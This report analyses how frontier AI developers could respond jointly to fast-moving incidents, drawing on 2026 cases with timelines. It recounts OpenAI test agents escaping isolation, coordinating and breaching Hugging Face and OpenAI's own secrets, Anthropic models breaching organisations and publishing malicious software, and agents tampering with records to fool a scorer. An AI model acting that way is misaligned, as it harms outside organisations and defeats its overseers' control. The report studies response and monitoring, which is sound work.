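# Rapid Joint Response by Frontier AI Developers to Fast-Moving Incidents

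## What a fast incident and a joint response are

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for customers, but their models resemble one another, run in a few companies' cloud data centres and are handled by the same contractors. An accident or an attack can therefore affect several developers before any of them understands it. In late July 2026 Irregular, a company that runs security tests on AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as one issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). A journalist had connected three of the four companies' cases by 11 August (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic,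 and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

Few people in the field still dispute that managing AI risks requires cooperation. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration of 9 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Ten AI companies signed it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes the same point about the whole process from spotting a risk to responding to it. This general agreement doesn't commit anyone to a particular action or specify which events would call for one.

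An **incident** is an event in which an AI system, or someone using or attacking one, causes or nearly causes serious harm. Including near misses makes this definition broader than most legal ones. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their escalation criteria on ten documented incidents and compared the criteria with two statutes. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if death, bodily injury or property damage results. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it.) The EU AI Act also ties "serious incidents" to harm that has already occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Such a rule may serve a regulator who wants a record, but it is a poor trigger for a response, because containment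 is easiest before the harm occurs. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

The word "serious" is there to prevent the opposite error, in which a company calls its rivals about so many incidents that they stop answering. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported that AI companies were going through "tens of thousands" of security incidents in September 2026.

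A **fast-moving incident** is one whose harm grows substantially within hours, so a late response achieves much less. If H(t) is the harm done by hour t and H(end) is the total harm if nobody steps in, action that takes effect at hour T can prevent at most H(end) − H(T). In a fast-moving incident, that difference shrinks steeply over a working day.

A case from autumn 2026 shows how quickly an incident can escalate. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz traced the use of two stolen access keys, which companies use to pay for AI models. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of obtaining it. One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day for several days, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, a flood of calls began, reaching about 800,000 in 30 hours before the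 victim fixed the problem. If the calls came at a steady rate, roughly 27,000 an hour, a victim who reacted ten hours into the flood would have avoided two thirds of them, and one who reacted after 24 hours only a fifth. Revoking the key during the quiet days would have avoided nearly all of them. Wiz put the combined cost of the two cases at over $100,000 at list prices, a modest sum, so the example illustrates the speed of an incident more than its severity.

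Much serious harm develops slowly. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people a week, or roughly 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm doesn't begin at a particular moment, and responding an hour later makes little difference. Developers may well need common standards to address it, but an emergency line between them would not help.

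A **joint response** is containment or mitigation that two or more developers carry out under an arrangement made beforehand. The term excludes separate responses, such as four companies each repairing their own systems and publishing on their own schedules. It also excludes responses that executives improvise by phone during the incident, even successful ones. The requirement for prior arrangement draws on past crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites work by the think tank Chatham House on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, in each of which the response networks formed during the crisis. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that AI developers can count on learning in the same way, since harms may be larger and response times shorter.

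Mengesha also finds that the developers' published safety policies contain triggers, named decision-makers and promises to withhold a model that lacks safeguards, but little about what one company would do when another is in trouble. As a result, people would be having the critical conversations for the first time during a crisis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap in Anthropic's policy, which promised to develop procedures for stolen weights, for severe jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and for pausing training, but did not mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026.

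### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities whose names people often use interchangeably. The FMF is the industry body through which six large developers share safety and security information under an agreement of March 2025. Information sharing is continuous. Companies, researchers and governments exchange findings about threats and weaknesses with one another before any particular incident has occurred. Incident reporting begins when an event meets set criteria. The company then notifies a designated authority, usually because a law requires it and usually within a fixed period. Incident response is the work of containing the incident, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and with incomplete knowledge.

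A duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and the FMF warns against assuming that it does. A report goes to an authority, which usually cannot switch off a model or revoke a key on a company's servers. It does not go to the rival that runs the same vulnerable software. It also comes late by design. The FMF wants deadlines long enough for a company to analyse what went wrong, which is sensible for a report but far too slow for containment. Nor does a legal duty to report ensure that the company or the agency has an engineer on call overnight.

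Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would be subject to any duty to report, so they have an interest in keeping such duties narrow. The FMF's arguments about definitions therefore deserve some caution, but its point about capacity holds regardless of who makes it. In slides of the same title for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the FMF added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

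The brief, however, assigns response mainly to the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams. It lists lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors, government agencies and "sector-specific bodies" as possible outside help, but omits other developers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closer to describing a joint response. It notes that an incident can cascade across organisations, and calls for standard playbooks setting out when providers, deployers and regulators should escalate and how they should contain an incident.

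### Which incidents need more than one company

Whether a joint response has anything to add depends on who holds the means of stopping the harm.

When a model acts outside its authorised scope, meaning that it does things its developer or user did not permit, one company can often handle the response alone. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can turn it off. OpenAI said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it can roll a model back worldwide or restrict its use of tools, and that it had used the rollback after an update left GPT-4o overly flattering. Other companies have to act once the model has reached their systems. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes such a case, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing intruded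 into another company's systems over several days.

Other developers are also needed when nobody knows whose model is involved. In one of the ten cases in Gomez and colleagues, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Neither the agent's operator nor its underlying model has been identified. Any developer might have been able to stop the agent, but each would first have had to search its own logs for it.

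Responding to stolen weights almost always takes several companies. The developer can close the security hole that let the weights out, but it cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machine. Cloud providers have to look for the copy and refuse to run it, and rival developers need a warning because the thief may be able to get into their systems the same way. The Russian business outlet Инк described a chain of break-ins in October 2026 that shows how such a theft can move through several companies. On 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted machines for Fireworks AI, a company that gives programmers access to open models, had a security failure. A day later the intruders were inside Fireworks' development systems, where they reached model weights and datasets, among other things. Fireworks noticed suspicious activity that same day, but the damage spread to its customers Uber, Notion and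 Cursor, and Cursor blocked the last of the intruders' activity only on 1 November. The case is a better example of how a weight theft can happen than of how dangerous one can be, because anyone may download the original weights of an open model.

Another reason for joint action is that when misuse is spread across several companies' services, each company sees only part of it. In a campaign against financial firms in South Korea, an attacker allegedly used Chinese-developed models to steal bank customers' data, then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for help finding places to sell it. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports this, citing Axios and the security firm CrowdStrike. If Anthropic closes such an account, the attacker can still use the other models. The case also suggests a limit to joint action, since a group of only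 American developers would see just one part of the campaign. When misuse stays on one service, the company that runs it can act alone. In another of the ten cases, Anthropic detected and disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code.

When many models share a flaw, developers divide the work differently. Each has to repair its own model, but they need to warn each other and agree to some extent on timing, because a company that publishes the flaw early gives attackers a method that still works on other models. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, which planted false stories for AI developers to collect as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time. Pravda was a slow incident,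 whereas a newly discovered jailbreak that worked on every leading model would be a fast one. The Pravda case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on pooled data. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors uncovered the network, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers would have missed it even with perfect visibility across companies.

### The response delay

How much harm a response prevents depends on the time T from the start of an incident to effective action. That time is a sum:

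*T* = detection + attribution + notification + decision + execution

A burst pipe in a block of flats illustrates all five terms. Detection lasts until a tenant notices the stain on the ceiling. Attribution means finding the flat the water is coming from; with AI, it means establishing which model, company or person caused the incident. Notification is the time it takes to reach those who have to act, such as the caretaker, who may be asleep. Decision means settling whether to cut off the water for the whole building, including tenants unaffected by the leak. Execution means walking to the cellar and turning the valve, which may have rusted.

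The water keeps running during all of these steps, but the steps don't have to happen strictly in order. A caretaker can skip attribution by closing the main valve before anyone knows which flat is leaking, though this inconveniences everyone. Developers face the same trade-off when they consider restricting a service before they know whose model or customer is at fault.

The companies could set up a standing council, a permanent body on which every member has a seat and which members can convene at any time. The council could shorten notification just by keeping a list of duty officers who answer the phone, and shorten decision by settling in advance who may order what. It could help with attribution if members compared their logs. It could do little to shorten execution beyond demanding drills, because execution depends mostly on engineering inside each company, which determines whether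 a rollback takes minutes or days.

Detection time is the hardest part of the delay for a council to shorten. Gomez and colleagues observe that for most types of incident, only the developer can see the early signs, and the developer has the least institutional reason to report them. If a company takes two days to notice an intrusion, a council that decides in ten minutes instead of six hours cuts the total delay by just over a tenth.

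Much of the case for a joint body rests on an exception, which is an incident that reaches companies one after another. A warning from the first victim can then take the place of detection at the next. In the stolen-key cases, Wiz found that the same version of the same program had probed both keys before the mass abuse began. One victim could have passed that signature to the other if there had been a channel and a reason to use it. But a warning helps only if the company that receives it can decide and act before most of the harm is done. What kind of body, with what powers, could make T short enough for that?

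## How long the incidents of 2026 took to find, trace and stop

The time a joint body could save depends on how long developers take to find, trace and stop incidents without one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers the best measurements, because Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, each reconstructed it from their own logs. Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test but had not intended the agents to attack anyone outside it.

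### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, gives a chronology in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off. At 16:01 the same day, agents began leaving each other messages on a shared server.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted those messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days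 at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company.

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Within 26 minutes they had posted working credentials for the company's systems on their message board. At 16:07 they ran their first command on one of the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several computing clusters. At 00:50 on Monday 13 July they were downloading private source code. The last action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 that day, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Dubach notes that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on the 13th.

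These intervals can be used to estimate what a faster response would have prevented. A response that took half an hour would have been too late to protect the first credentials. One that took effect within 11 hours would have kept the agents from running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and one within 44 hours would have protected the source code.

The agents were busiest on the first day. Of the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered, 7,677 fell on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents had taken about 94% of their recorded actions by the end of Sunday the 12th, but the source code was stolen 50 minutes later, so a count of actions is a poor measure of harm. The agents slowed down partly because test runs were ending, and not only because Hugging Face resisted. Wijk and colleagues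 found that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every agent they had identified as a central coordinator of the attack.

It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests detection on Saturday the 11th. Both could be right if an automatic system flagged the intrusion on Saturday and staff took it up only later. Hugging Face wrote that it had since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which hints at such a delay but doesn't confirm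 it.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. At that point, neither company knew that the model was OpenAI's.

At 12:03 on 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, where agents had begun another intrusion. Responders started stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. By then agents had read 956 secrets, such as access tokens, from an internal store. OpenAI still saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.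 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models that had driven the attack. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

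The incident also affected outside companies other than Hugging Face. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software that ran on the agents' shared server, about a flaw that agents had exploited in late June. On 9 July agents broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the later attack. They also stored files in a user's account at a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's chronology does not record when Modal, its customer or Organization 1 learned of this.

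Paganini (2026) cites a July Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had learned of it. OpenAI replied that the article had "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. The dates OpenAI published in August support Reuters' main point.

### Other incidents of the year

For most other incidents, the published dates allow a count only in days or weeks.

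On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fortune was covering the case by 23 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) includes attacks that affected Australian and American government websites among dozens of incidents that OpenAI acknowledged after July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026), he said this was because staff had to search petabytes of agents' logs and work with the organisations affected, taking the most severe cases first.

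Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Willison notes that the testing company Irregular hosted some of these tests, as well as one in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website. Irregular had made up a name for the target that happened to match a real web address.

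Among Irregular's other clients, OpenAI had published its account by 5 August and Meta by 11 August, while Google followed only in mid-September.

The most recent incident, on 20 September, has the most precise timing after July's. During a training run, an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the system that should have ended the run automatically failed. OpenAI confirmed the failure in its own report. According to Business Standard's summary of that report, staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent's unauthorised access began before that acknowledgement, so it lasted longer than two and a half hours unless the agent gave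 it up by itself. OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company strengthened its security in August.

In the table, "notice" means the first dated notice to the victim or to the public. A company may have told a victim privately before that.

| Case | Act | Discovery | Notice | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: 11–13 July; OpenAI: 19 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face: 20 July; public: 21 July | 9 days from first theft of data to notice |
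| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | No published date | Public by 23 September | Up to 14 weeks from act to publication |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By late July | Public: 30 July | Up to 4 months from act to publication |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Before late July | Late July | Public by 5 August | About 2 weeks at most from discovery |
| Meta, Irregular's test | Before late July | Late July | Public by 11 August | About 3 weeks at most from discovery |
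| Google, Irregular's test | Before late July | Late July | Public in mid-September | About 7 weeks from discovery |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | Same day, reportedly within 15 minutes | Public: 25 September | 5 days to publication; over 2½ hours to stop |

### Which part of the delay was longest

In OpenAI's July incident, the response delay was 11 days and 17½ hours, counted from the first internet access to the first stopped runs. The alert came on 19 July, 5½ hours before the end of that period, so detection seems to account for 98% of the delay.

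That figure treats the alert of 19 July as the moment of detection, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of security test that later led to the attack. The staff on call advised that the activity did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared server, and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

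Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were doing things they should not, and in which test. The company failed first in passing on information internally, since the people in charge of incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages meant, and then in deciding what to do. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Better detection tools would not have helped on 27 June, but a rule requiring staff to stop any test in which agents probe the surrounding network might have.

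Hugging Face contained the intrusion within 58 hours of the first theft of data, but it took at least another week to learn whose agents were responsible. Attribution took by far the longest, but it did not delay containment, because a victim can shut out an intruder without identifying it.

Detection was almost certainly the longest stage in Anthropic's case. The earliest breaches dated from April, and the company disclosed them within days of Irregular's warning in late July. For the Medicare portal, the published dates don't distinguish the time OpenAI took to find the access from the time it took to report it.

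Google and Meta had little to detect or attribute once Irregular had told them, since the testing company knew whose model it was running. In both cases, the longest interval anyone can date runs from that warning to publication. It counts towards the response delay only if the owners of the breached systems had not yet been told. If they had been told privately, the seven weeks Google took to publish did not harm them, though other customers of Irregular might have wanted to know sooner.

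On 20 September, detection took minutes, and attribution took no time because the agent was in OpenAI's own training run. The automatic stop, which should have made a decision unnecessary, didn't work. Business Standard reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Most of the delay therefore came from deciding what to do.

In August OpenAI had announced that staff should pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit about fivefold. OpenAI had also written that it was working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, but on 20 September someone did answer.

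OpenAI has said that in the July incident, its new system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The quick alarm in September makes this claim somewhat more believable. But an alert might not have prevented the breach, since the staff on call in June also had an alarm and let the test go on.

### What people outside the company knew

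Hugging Face had the best evidence of who was behind the attack. While removing the agents, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. By 16 July the staff could tell that the attacking software resembled a tool for security research. They also found the name of OpenAI's server, but OpenAI's report does not give the date they found it. Only a few companies were likely to be running agents this capable at that scale. If Hugging Face had been able to ask all of them on 13 July whether they had a security test running that weekend, OpenAI could have checked its schedule.

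The answer would have come too late to help Hugging Face. It might still have prevented the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, in which agents running on another model reused secret keys left over from the earlier activity. But this is uncertain, because OpenAI did not suspect its own agents even though the two companies were in contact on 17 July and the attack was public by then.

Other AI developers could have helped with the investigation, but their safeguards hindered it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose providers it does not name. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and reported finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take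 days. It could have avoided this problem if it had had a phone number for each provider and a way to prove that it was the victim of an attack.

The earliest outside warning could have come from a Modal customer. Agents first ran code in the customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, 44 hours before they took any data from Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the customer noticed. Even if it had, it would have had no reason to expect Hugging Face to be the next target.

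Testing companies and government evaluators often learn of an incident before the developer does, as Irregular did in July. OpenAI's account of security tests by outside evaluators describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had let agents use the internet during a simulated attack and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice acted outside the limits of the test. Such evaluators are few and work for several developers at once, so a joint body would benefit a good deal from including them on its notification list.

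Independent researchers found some cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month the research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when he published. Both groups worked from traces that agents had left outside OpenAI, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes detect incidents as well as attribute them, though rarely within hours.

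### How far one can generalise

These seven cases are a small, non-random sample. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Only two of the seven cases have timings in hours. Both involve OpenAI, and most of those timings come from the company itself. Wijk and colleagues had access to over a thousand full transcripts of the agents' work, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation and response, so they could not confirm when the company noticed or how quickly it acted.

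Nearly all the cases also come from tests or training, which could bias the delays either way. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it applies to products would have caught the July attack, so an incident involving a released model might be found sooner. But the July agents were not trying to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wanted to tamper with their records, their stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer. A thief or a hostile state would take more care to hide, so detection would probably take longer.

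None of these incidents required several developers to act at the same time. Hugging Face could shut the agents out and OpenAI could switch them off, each acting alone. Irregular's four clients each had their own case to deal with. The delays of 2026 are therefore a fair guide to how fast one company finds and stops its own agents, but no one has measured how long several rivals would need to agree on a joint response and carry it out.

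## What frontier developers have already agreed to do together

By early December 2026, the leading developers had one working channel for exchanging safety information, several joint declarations and a plan for a standards body. None of the published texts requires a company to take any specific action when another company has an incident. How much each arrangement would help in a fast-moving incident depends on who belongs to it, what its members promised, who can convene them, whether they can make decisions as a group, and whether anyone has used it under time pressure.

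### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety-relevant information. The companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its May 2026 brief, the FMF first had to build a legal and technical framework that would let competitors talk candidly without giving away intellectual property or breaking antitrust law.

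The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attempt, how the attackers get in and what technical traces they leave.
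- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

A theft of model weights would clearly count as a threat. The members are also well placed to respond to one, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud services. The July attack on Hugging Face is a less clear case, because the agents broke into a company's servers and were not trying to reach a frontier model. OpenAI could have told the other members what its agents had proved able to do. But Hugging Face, which most needed to ask whose agents they were, is not one of the six members.

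The FMF lists nine purposes for which a member may use what it learns from the others. Members may use it to detect threats, monitor their systems, strengthen safeguards, and find and fix their own weaknesses. They may also use it to train models more safely, evaluate them, do safety research and write internal policies. The ninth purpose is incident response, but the FMF describes this as improving response plans "in advance". In an emergency, a member that received a warning could still quickly patch its model or search its logs, since safeguards and detection are both on the list. The list does not mention measures that several companies would carry out together, such as suspending the same customer everywhere or delaying a release until all of them have repaired a shared flaw.

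If an FMF member discovers a jailbreak that works on every leading model, it may tell the other five members, and they may use the warning to repair their safeguards. The published description includes no duty to warn them, no deadline for doing so and no guarantee that anyone will be available to receive a warning outside working hours. xAI and the Chinese developers would not be warned through this channel. The FMF says it wants to bring in more developers and is exploring how to share information with governments.

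The FMF deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that companies stop sharing information once they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. It also wants to keep sharing separate from legal reporting duties, because a company will tell its rivals less if every conversation might oblige it to report to a regulator. This argument is reasonable particularly for near misses, which offer the earliest warnings and which companies are reluctant to put on the official record.

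This confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the channel works. In a self-assessment, the FMF, which is the members' own organisation, says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but its brief gives no examples and no figures for how quickly information travelled.

In 2026, members reportedly also used the forum to counter distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another one on its outputs. Comparing records helps because a copier can spread queries over many accounts and several providers. But stopping the copying protects members' revenue as well as safety, so this cooperation is weak evidence of what they would tell one another about their own failures, or how quickly.

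Irregular's warning in late July was a better test, since all four companies that received it belong to the FMF. They may well have exchanged information in private, as the agreement allows, but they published separately. The FMF's brief doesn't describe a procedure for calling an emergency meeting or a vote by which members could have agreed on a common date.

### The August letter and the White House Accord

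More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a "collective response" to AI-enabled cyberattacks in an open letter in August 2026. The letter is about building stronger defences over the following months, rather than responding jointly to an incident. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that the signatories want frontier developers to give defenders access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, and to improve their own testing. They also ask governments to share intelligence and coordinate cyber defence. The letter gives no funding figures.

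The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more specific, though most of it concerns what each company does internally. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out the four layers in the one-page text: a company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

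These layers could shorten the response delay inside a company. The controls are meant to keep models from unintentionally breaking into technical systems, as happened in July, and an auditor might have asked why staff let the tests continue after the June alarm. But none of the four layers involves another developer. The signatories' only joint promise is to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices. The accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law. The heads of several other companies, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

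On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January. The administration can therefore convene the signatories, but this meeting doesn't show that it could do so at short notice or on a weekend, since it took place more than two months after the signing and mainly concerned implementation.

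### The Paris Call

The wording of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closer to promising a joint response. Its signatories made three sets of commitments, on evaluating frontier models, on the responsibilities of everyone involved, and on information sharing and early warning. The commitments that matter most in an emergency concern, from strongest to weakest, shutdowns, alerts and a possible cooperation mechanism.

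Developers commit "to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The full text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) explicitly applies this to training and internal use, which is useful given that OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September. But the developers promised only to have a way to shut a model down. They did not agree on any event that would require them to use it, and no other signatory gained the right to ask them to. The words "within their control" also exclude stolen weights and models that a developer has published for anyone to download.

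The declaration's signatories say they are committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call the deployment of rapid alert systems "essential" for preventing risks that cascade from one system to another and for preparing collective responses. They do not specify who will build the alert systems, by when, who will receive the alerts, how rapid they must be, or what a collective response would consist of. BetaKit's summary says the companies committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong in order "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats", but in the official text that phrase belongs to a separate passage about alerts.

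The passage on a cooperation mechanism is weaker still. The signatories recognise the value "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Read strictly, this only acknowledges that exploring a mechanism would be worthwhile, although it is usually taken as a promise to explore one. Nobody has the task, and there is no deadline.

The same part of the text does lay some useful groundwork. It covers information shared directly between AI companies as well as between companies and governments, and it extends to near misses by including "precursor signals of serious harm". The signatories also see value in classifying incidents the same way. This could save time in an emergency, because a duty officer could tell from an alert's grade how serious the sender thinks the incident is.

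Published lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's list of 10 November 2026 has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, counts six states and ten companies. It leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, which may explain the additional states but not why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list.

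Amazon, Google and Meta, three of the FMF's six members, appear on neither list. The United States and China are also missing from both, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies at the centre of the July incident, both signed, so they now at least share a stated commitment to early warning.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk, and BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, was more positive, saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents.

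CeSIA's criticism is fair when applied to joint response, but penalties alone would not fix the problem. The signatories would first have to make the passage on alerts specific enough to enforce, such as by setting the number of hours within which a company must warn a named list of others. The missing risk limits also matter for speed. If the companies had agreed in advance which events are serious enough to require action, they could use those limits as triggers instead of arguing about them during the incident.

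Industry and governments still issue general declarations. On 4 December, executives from six technology companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, attended the launch of King Charles III's Dumfries House Principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

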